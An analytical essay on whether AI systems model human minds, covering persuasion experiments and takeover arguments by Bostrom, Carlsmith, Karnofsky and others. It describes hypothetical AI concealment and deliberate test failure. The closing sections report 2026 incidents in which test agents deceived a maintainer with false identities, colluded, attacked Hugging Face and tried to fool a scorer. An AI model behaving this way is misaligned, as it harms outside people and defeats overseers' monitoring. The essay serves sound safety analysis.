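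A good reply to the example is that the second fundraiser lacks a theory of mind only because he knows so little about Steve. Suppose his records grow until he can also predict what Steve will say when asked why he gave, and how Steve will react to finding the lamp. He would no longer get anything wrong, so anyone who still denied that he had a theory of mind would be talking about the form of his model. For most practical purposes, a system that can predict the beliefs people report has a theory of mind. Even so, the second fundraiser can collect a lot of money before his ignorance matters.

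By this standard, language models have at least some theory of mind, because they can answer many questions about nested beliefs. But a system that can predict what someone would say about their beliefs may not use that ability when trying to influence them.

### Reading behaviour and reading minds

Researchers who study chimpanzees have had much the same argument since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee competed for two pieces of food. One piece was in the open and the other was behind a barrier, where only the low-ranking chimpanzee could see it. Low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the hidden piece, as they would if they understood what their rival could see.

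Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that a rule about behaviour would produce the same choice. A chimpanzee might have learned to leave food alone when a high-ranking animal is facing it with nothing in between. To rule this out, researchers have to test the chimpanzee in a situation where it has never observed how others behave.

In 2015, Katja Karg and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees could use their own experience to work out what a person could see. The chimpanzees first learned, by looking through two covers, that one was see-through and the other opaque. In the test, both covers looked opaque from the chimpanzees' side, so they could tell what a person on the other side saw only by remembering their own experience. The chimpanzees used this experience when competing with the person for food, but not when they only had to follow the person's gaze. A sceptic can still propose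 a more complicated rule, such as "others fail to find things where I failed to find them". But a rule that covers new situations this well would let chimpanzees make many of the same predictions as attributing a mental state would.

Andrew Whiten suggested in the 1990s that animals that model minds differ from those that don't in how they organise what they have learned. Suppose any of ten events, such as a rattle or a shadow, can make a guard think somebody is at door B, and this thought can lead to any of eight actions. An intruder who links every event directly to every action has to learn 10 × 8 = 80 connections. If he instead links them all through a single representation of "she thinks somebody is at B", he needs only 10 + 8 = 18. When he discovers an eleventh event, he has to learn one new connection instead of eight. Limited data therefore favours developing something like a representation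 of belief, even in a system that nobody designed to have one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated the question as a choice between ways of predicting behaviour. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. The alternatives are to predict from physics or from what the thing was designed to do. In one of his examples, a woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to buy wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian who could calculate the movement of every particle would make the same prediction, but would be baffled that someone who knew so little physics could make it too.

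Dennett thought that having a belief amounts to being reliably predictable in this way. If he is right, a system that can predict everything Steve's belief leads him to do has captured the belief, whatever the system looks like inside. Capturing only the link between red lights and donations would not be enough.

### The MindGames experiments

Moore and colleagues designed a game, MindGames, to test whether language models use what they can infer about a person's mind. They distinguish associative theory of mind, which links cues to behaviour, from causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind means using that causal understanding to choose actions that will change someone's mind.

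In the game, a persuader tries to talk a target into choosing one of three proposals, such as three policies on language models. Each proposal may raise or lower three things, for example safety, speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. The researchers arranged the facts so that the target initially prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want, and would prefer another unwanted one if it knew everything. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and hold back two others. Someone who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability:

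(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*]

This is highest at six facts, where it is 7.5%.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that accepted every fact it was given and ignored all other arguments. It answered questions about its knowledge and values but never volunteered anything. The persuader could see this information in the "revealed" condition but had to ask for it in the "hidden" condition.

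In the second experiment, people played the target using values that the researchers assigned to them, and could earn a bonus for making the best choice by those values. In the third, they followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets:

| Target | Human persuader, hidden | o3, hidden | Human persuader, revealed | o3, revealed |
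|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 29% (202) | 6% (200) | 22% (199) | 65% (200) |
| People with assigned values | 34% (44) | 51% (43) | 35% (62) | 66% (35) |
| People with their own values | 37% (57) | 43% (23) | 54% (48) | 94% (18) |

Against the bot, o3 was good at choosing which facts to reveal once it knew the bot's mind, but bad at finding out what it needed to know. In the hidden condition it averaged 4.7 questions and 5.3 stated facts per game, whereas people averaged 6.1 questions and 2.5 stated facts. In one game, o3 spent three messages praising a proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust, both of which the bot disliked, before asking what the bot thought of either.

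*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern in an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, which persuaded the bot 78% of the time in the revealed condition and did no better than chance in the hidden one. That study also supplied the human results for the first experiment. In about 40% of games, people asked about everything the bot knew and valued, while no model did so in more than 23%.

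Moore and colleagues conclude that people have causal theory of mind and that o3's is probably only associative, but they accept that poor planning or poor memory could also explain o3's failure. A system can also understand causes without representing mental states, which complicates the distinction. After testing his lamp on random mornings, the second fundraiser knows what causes Steve's donations but still has no idea what Steve believes. Oddly, people did no better when they could see the bot's mental states than when they had to ask about them, so finding out about them can't have been their main problem.

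### Why were people easier to persuade than the bot?

When people with assigned values replaced the bot, o3 succeeded in half of its hidden games, even though it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant. To see why success rates rose, the researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. In the hidden condition, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Human persuaders, like o3, had mostly stopped relying on a careful choice of facts.

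By their assigned values, the targets' choices were as good as the bot's 81% of the time and better the other 19%. Some proposals were better for both players than the target's first choice. When two proposals were equally good, the bot kept to its first choice, but a person could go along with the persuader and lose nothing. People also volunteered information that the bot would have disclosed only if asked. Much of the extra success may therefore have come from targets who had no reason to resist.

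In the third experiment, persuaders could also try to change what people cared about. Some of o3's arguments relied on details that were not in the scenario. For example, when one person asked about marine life, o3 replied that 2% of a project's revenue would go towards restoring kelp and coral.

Moore and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that o3 may have succeeded by flooding people with information. In their second experiment, the number of facts a persuader revealed did not predict success, and longer messages were associated with less success after the researchers controlled for who was persuading.

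The samples in the last two experiments were small, partly because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match the values the target was supposed to be using. They kept 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. The 94% in the table is 17 wins in the 18 games they kept, out of 83 completed. When the researchers counted all completed games in the third experiment, o3's lead over people in the hidden condition became significant, but seeing the target's mind no longer helped o3 significantly. The experiments provide good evidence that o3 can persuade people without asking about their minds, but don't reliably show how much it gains from knowing them.

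OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and newer models may do better. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To make the guard believe that a key is still in the drawer, for example, a model could send her out before moving it. The table shows how often four of the models succeeded in the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

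| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants, who did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 74 tasks, GPT-5 gave the characters the right beliefs but failed a matching set of questions about what they believed, so influencing beliefs and answering questions about them are partly separate abilities. The models' results varied more than people's when the researchers moved the same task to a different setting, such as from a hotel to a wedding, which suggests that the models may have relied partly on associations between words.

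These results don't show that newer models have overcome o3's weakness. The model always had information about what everyone had seen, so it never had to find this out. The characters also went wherever it sent them, so it didn't need to deceive them to get them to move.

### What makes AI persuasive?

Much larger studies of political persuasion also suggest that a system needs to know little about a person to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Giving a model personal information about them, such as their initial opinion, age or party, increased its effect by only 0.43 points on average.

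Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that depend more on the listener's mind did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions about the listener's experiences.

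The researchers also tested a method close to the second fundraiser's. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At every turn, a language model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models but only 0.6 points to that of commercial models. It made a small open-source model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

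Personal information may have added so little because every AI model could already respond to what people wrote. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote in advance. Some of that gain could come from answering a person's objections, which requires some model of what they think. Some could also come from having room for more facts. The study can't separate the two effects.

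In a later study, AI systems competed with expert human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested the AI with its replies limited to roughly the length and speed of the debaters'. The effects below are measured against a conversation about something unrelated to politics:

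| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 | 13.9 |

Without its advantage in speed and volume, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. That advantage, like an army's greater numbers, doesn't depend on understanding the listener better. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in effect. The claims didn't have to be true, and people were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making false ones.

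The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The limited AI made about 12 claims per conversation. Coaching raised the debaters' number by 1.6, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five afterwards. They still matched the AI, so they must have been doing something else well. They may have chosen claims better suited to each listener, but the study didn't test this.

The AI also did better when it asked for money. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, people gave an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had talked about something unrelated. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

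### From willing listeners to opponents

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part and was paid to talk to a stranger. Some strongly disagreed with what they were asked to accept, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. But they opposed a policy, not the speaker. They lost nothing by changing their minds and had no reason to suspect that the speaker wanted to harm them. Even the rational bot, which defeated o3 just by ignoring rhetoric, wasn't an opponent, since it believed every fact it heard and told the truth about itself.

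A guard has more reason to be suspicious. Suppose the intruder phones her and claims to have seen somebody at door B. She goes there if she believes him and otherwise stays at A. If the call works with probability *b*, the intruder earns 3*b* on average by entering door A. This is more than his guaranteed 0.75 when *b* is above 1/4, and double that amount when *b* is 1/2. He can estimate *b* from earlier calls to other guards without knowing why some of them believed him.

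The next day she discovers that the call was a lie. If he calls again, she may take it as a sign that he is heading for A and stay there. If he expects this, he can call and then enter B. She may expect that too, and their modelling is now recursive. His record of first calls is no longer useful, just as the second fundraiser's records become useless when Steve finds the lamp. But if he had records of enough guards who had already been fooled once, he could predict her second response as he did her first. Distrust defeats a system that relies on associations when it creates a situation the system has no data about.

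The guard can also ignore every call and cover door A three nights in four, which holds him to 0.75 a night whatever he says. Economists have shown more generally that in a zero-sum game, messages that don't themselves change the payoffs can't help the sender against a listener who chooses the strategy with the best guaranteed result. But a guard who ignores every call will also miss genuine warnings, so she would do better to hang up and ring a colleague who can see door B.

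Nobody seems to have tested a persuasive AI on people who are trying to resist it and can learn from earlier attempts. Moore and colleagues expect people to have an advantage over models like o3 when targets think carefully about what they hear, but they didn't test this. The closest evidence from ordinary life is probably fraud, where people have been warned and have something to lose. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why some email fraudsters still claimed to be from Nigeria when so many people recognised the trick. An implausible story puts off anyone sceptical, which saves the fraudster from wasting time on people who would never pay. Because the victims select themselves, the fraudster doesn't need a model of any particular victim.

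Mass fraud works because the fraudster needs only a few people to respond. If one employee in a hundred would give their password to a stranger, an attacker who writes to 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one password, though any of the others might report the message. The odds are much lower when a plan depends on particular people. An attacker with a 48% chance of persuading each of five people would persuade all five only about 2.5% of the time. Sometimes a single refusal is enough to stop the plan, as when a volunteer who maintained a software project refused to accept an AI agent's code despite pressure from the agent.

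## Do arguments that AI could defeat humanity depend on modelling humans?

Most well-known arguments that AI could defeat humanity involve AI systems with some understanding of people, but the arguments depend on that understanding to very different degrees. In some, an AI has to hide its intentions from people who are looking for signs of trouble. In others, AI systems win because there are so many of them, or because people hand over control without realising that they have anything to defend. One way to distinguish the arguments is to ask how much of each would still hold if AI systems were bad at anticipating human reactions.

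### Hiding until nobody can respond

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that could give a machine power over people. Two involve predicting people directly: strategising, which includes overcoming intelligent opposition, and social manipulation, which includes modelling people's psychology to persuade them. The other four are improving its own intelligence, hacking, technological research and making money.

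Bostrom's takeover scenario implies that the machine needs at least second-order theory of mind, though he doesn't specify a level himself. The machine prepares in secret and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. Until then it behaves well so that its developers will think it is safe, and it may even fail some tests on purpose so that its progress doesn't alarm them. It therefore has to represent what they believe about its intentions, which is second-order reasoning. If they suspect that it is pretending, it also has to consider what they think it wants them to believe, which adds at least one more order. After it strikes, it has little need to predict anyone, because Bostrom imagines weapons that reach everybody at about the same time.

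A machine that couldn't anticipate human reactions would probably fail during the secret preparation, because a single clumsy lie could lead its developers to shut it down. Bostrom's partial answer is that a machine good at improving itself could acquire the abilities it lacked. But to get better at predicting people, it would have to collect evidence about how they react without making them suspicious.

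Some critics doubt that superior intelligence would let a machine control people. Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, and that faster thinking can't replace this. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, made a similar case in a 2016 talk, using animals as examples. He said Einstein would have struggled to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that emus in Western Australia defeated soldiers with machine guns in 1932 by scattering. The emu example is less reassuring than it seems, because hunters claimed about 57,000 government bounties for killing emus in six months of 1934. There were enough hunters, with plenty of time, that they didn't need to understand emus better.

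### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) defines a dangerous system partly by its "strategic awareness", meaning that it plans with a reasonably accurate model of what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the world. First-order predictions could be enough. The system has to know that people who discover its plan will try to stop it, but it doesn't have to know what they think it expects of them. Deceiving overseers about its goals, as in Bostrom's scenario, would take a further order of modelling. Carlsmith thinks some systems might do that, but his definition doesn't require it.

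He gave each of his premises a probability, assuming that the ones before it were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build capable, planning systems with strategic awareness | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
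| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. The fifth premise would be weakened most if AI systems were bad at anticipating human reactions. If its probability fell from 40% to 10% and the others stayed the same, the total would fall to 1.3%. A system that couldn't anticipate human reactions at all would also lack strategic awareness, so the argument wouldn't apply to it.

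Carlsmith anticipates the main reply, which is that people would learn from early failures and try to correct them, and that power-seeking systems might also compete with one another. Partly for these reasons, he doesn't treat the fifth premise as certain. The reply is weaker if the early failures are hard to recognise, which again depends on how well the systems can hide them.

### Winning by numbers

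Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trained the first human-level system could therefore use the same computers to run a great many copies:

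number of copies = computation used in training / (computation per second for one copy × seconds of use)

For example, if training took 10^30 operations and each copy needed 10^14 operations a second, the computers could run about 300 million copies for a year. Nobody knows the true figures, but even if each copy needed a hundred times more computation, there would be three million copies, more than the number of active soldiers in any country. The copies could also earn money and pay for more computers. Karnofsky concludes that an AI population as large as humanity's, with human-like skills and a wish to disempower people, would be a problem for all of civilisation.

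"Human-like skills" presumably include an ordinary ability to anticipate people, so this argument still assumes some modelling, but it doesn't require the AI systems to be better at it than their opponents. They would need this ability most at the beginning, when people can still switch off the computers they run on. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies through promises, deception or threats. The allies would then buy property and computers for the systems, making it hard for the authorities to see what was happening.

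If the copies couldn't predict people, they wouldn't know who was likely to accept such an offer and who would call the police. They could still contact thousands of people and wait for a few to agree, as email fraudsters do, but everyone who refused could raise the alarm. A large population of copies would be much less useful without a secure base, because a huge army can win a Colonel Blotto game only if it can reach the battlefields.

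In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether capability turns into power this easily. People and institutions decide how much control to give AI systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to give it slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, disputes this in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, citing the chatbot Grok. An untested update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. Its owners withdrew it briefly, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

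The episode is good evidence that people tolerate unreliable AI when they are only asking it questions, but weaker evidence that they would let it run a power station. Still, the AI copies Karnofsky describes would need only a few careless institutions that could provide money, equipment and a place to operate.

### Losing without a contest

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways people could lose control. In the first, companies and governments use AI to improve whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first this also reduces actual crime, but later the easiest way to lower the number is to discourage people from reporting crimes or to give them a false sense of security. The same thing happens in many other areas, until people can no longer tell what is going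 on or steer it.

Each system in this scenario only has to find out which actions improve the figures, much as the second fundraiser found out that a red light increased Steve's donations. It doesn't have to plan against anyone. The scenario could therefore happen even if AI systems had no theory of mind, as long as they could learn how people respond on average. Systems that couldn't learn that would be bad at their jobs, and nobody would give them so much control.

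Christiano accepts that people would, for a while, notice when their figures improved but their lives didn't, and would choose better measures. He thinks this would become harder as AI systems grew more capable, since they could improve each new measure at the public's expense too. His argument therefore depends more on how quickly people can fix their measures than on how well an AI system understands people.

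His second scenario requires more modelling. Some systems come to seek influence, and they do well in training because they understand what their trainers are looking for. They keep behaving well while people can correct them. Then a war or some other shock causes many systems to fail at once, and people can't recover control. Training could produce the same good behaviour without the systems planning it, as weeding by hand produced barnyard grass that looks like rice. But behaviour selected in normal times might not help the systems in a crisis, when the people they depend on would act differently.

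*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the first scenario to whole societies. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace all three, that reason disappears. This would happen more slowly if AI were poor at anticipating human reactions, because people would keep the jobs that require that skill, such as management and diplomacy. It might still happen, since those jobs could employ far fewer people than the economy needs now.

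### A general claim of superiority

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it. They think people should be as confident of losing to a superhuman AI as they would be of losing to the chess engine Stockfish, even though they can't say how either would win. On this view, anticipating human reactions is one part of a general ability that the AI would have anyway.

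Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the claim with a story, not meant as a forecast, about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes its developer's control, earns money and recruits people who don't know what it is. It later causes a disease, and people hand over more computers in the hope that AI will find cures. Sable's plan depends heavily on people reacting as it expects, but the argument behind the story depends much less on this, because they think an AI that failed by one route would find another, perhaps using technology that nobody has yet imagined.

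These arguments are open to doubt if they assume that an AI good at science and engineering would be equally good at predicting people. The evidence for that assumption is mixed so far. OpenAI's o3 was good at choosing which facts to reveal but poor at finding out what its target knew, and in simulated nuclear crises, models described dangers but then left them out of their forecasts. Stockfish is also a problematic example, because it lost most of its games to an amateur when it started without its queen. An AI running on its developer's computers would also start from a weak position, though Leela's developers needed only a few years to build an engine that plays chess well from a weak starting position.

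Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its case depends on AI improving very abruptly. If progress were gradual, people would meet weaker versions of Sable first and learn from them. They might also have help from AI systems nearly as capable as the one they were fighting. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that lessons from weaker systems may not apply to a much stronger one, and that its single chance to surprise people may be enough.

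### Could developers leave people out?

If an AI's understanding of people makes it more dangerous, developers could try to build AI without that understanding. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). The post uses "human models" broadly, to cover anything an AI learns about human values from what people say, do or approve of, as well as attempts to imitate human thinking for other purposes. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted safety researchers to begin prioritising approaches that work well without such models, according to MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019).

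One of their main reasons was that human models make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a bridge using only physics. If the design has a fault, there is no particular reason for it to be hidden, so an engineer has a fair chance of finding it. Now suppose the AI also models what engineers approve of and searches for designs they will accept. It may settle on one whose faults are those engineers tend to miss. The engineer's approval is then weaker evidence that the design is sound, even if the AI never intended to deceive anyone.

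An AI that knew nothing about people would also find it hard to carry out Bostrom's plan, because it couldn't tell what would make its developers suspicious. But it could still do harm. Pluribus beat professional poker players without any data about people, and an AI that knew only engineering could build something dangerous. It might also harm people by accident, because it wouldn't know what they want to protect.

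The most obvious objection is that an AI that doesn't model humans would be less useful. A program such as AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins without a model of its users, but an assistant, a teacher or a negotiator needs one, and people will pay for those services. A company that left human models out would probably lose customers to one that included them. It would also have to find another way to specify what the AI should do, because the usual methods rely on human examples and approval.

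Another difficulty is that an AI may learn about people when nobody intends it to. Even a technical task contains information about whoever set it. A request to design a chair reveals roughly how big people are and how their legs bend. The timing of requests reveals when people sleep. And if a single representation of a belief, such as "she thinks somebody is at B", makes many predictions easier, as in Whiten's account of animals, training may produce one even if nobody asks for it.

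Language models are the extreme case, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training text, and the resulting models knew little about it and were hard to retrain. That material was a small part of the data, whereas information about what people want and believe appears in nearly every novel, email and argument, so removing it would leave very little to learn from. Most developers now add to this information by also training their models on human ratings.

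### A maintainer who refused

Two incidents in July 2026 provide some evidence of how AI agents behave when people respond to them, though neither was a takeover attempt.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the first group of agents. It gave them a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

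This agent clearly tried to anticipate human reactions. After someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces part of the technical report in which the agent plans a supportive comment from a second account. It decided to wait a few minutes after its own reply so that the support would look independent. It was therefore considering what readers would infer about how the two accounts were related, which comes close to second-order theory of mind. AISI published this passage as a summary of the model's reasoning, not in the model's own words, so the plan may sound clearer than it was.

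The agent understood people better than it understood its own situation. It seems to have chosen the project because it mistakenly thought the project was connected to the exercise. Its pretence didn't help much either, because the person who suspected the code had opened it in an isolated environment for dangerous software. That precaution works whether or not anyone can guess what a stranger intends. Like a guard who covers door A three nights in four, a careful maintainer can mostly avoid having to outguess an opponent. However, AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding.

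It is unclear whether the agent thought it was dealing with real people, and AISI considers the evidence mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that the website was probably real, but it apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the evaluation. An agent that takes its opponents for characters in a test might deceive them more readily but less carefully. Scientific American reported that AISI declined to give interviews, so the public account is still largely AISI's own, although AISI plans an independent review.

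AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, but it also didn't forbid deception, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. This gives some support to the AI Futures Project's doubts about institutional caution, since AISI exists to look for such risks.

### Agents who barely thought about people

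The second incident was much larger. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on another cybersecurity test when about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found in about 1,300 records of agents' actions and thoughts.

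These agents were preoccupied with defeating an automated scorer. Many of them had tasks that could not be completed as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out the answers they needed, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it.

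As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed the check the agents expected. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their detailed model of their opponent was wrong, much like those of the simulated players who became paranoid by reasoning deeply.

The agents' mistake is also relevant to Karnofsky's argument about numbers. The agents had read the same research paper and shared their conclusions, so hundreds of them made the same wrong guess. A large population of similar copies may be no better than one copy at predicting what an opponent will do. But the agents also divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. That sort of cooperation would make a large population powerful.

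METR found that agents reasoned only rarely and weakly about how to avoid detection by people. There were a few possible cases:

- Some agents gave malicious changes dull, misleading descriptions.
- One agent requested access to data from a stolen account that looked well established, because its owner seemed more likely to get approval.
- Another considered keeping a method to itself, so that heavy use by other agents wouldn't prompt Hugging Face to fix the weakness.

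The last two agents predicted how people would react without needing to consider what people expected of them. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, one of them noticed that its access had stopped working, wrongly assumed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait.

This doesn't show that the agents couldn't think about people. Most of their work involved computers, so they had little occasion to. At least once, an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. METR also relied heavily on AI to search the records, and it warns that it could have missed stronger examples.

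The agents got deep into a company's systems within about two days while giving little thought to the people who ran those systems. This is good evidence that agents can do serious damage through numbers and speed without much modelling of minds. It is less clear how they would have fared against a determined response. Most of the leading agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, so Hugging Face was shutting out an attack that had already weakened a lot. The agents also hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by then.

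One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. The investigators learned so much because the agents wrote down what they were doing and made little effort to hide it from people. Agents that thought more about who might read those records could leave far less evidence.
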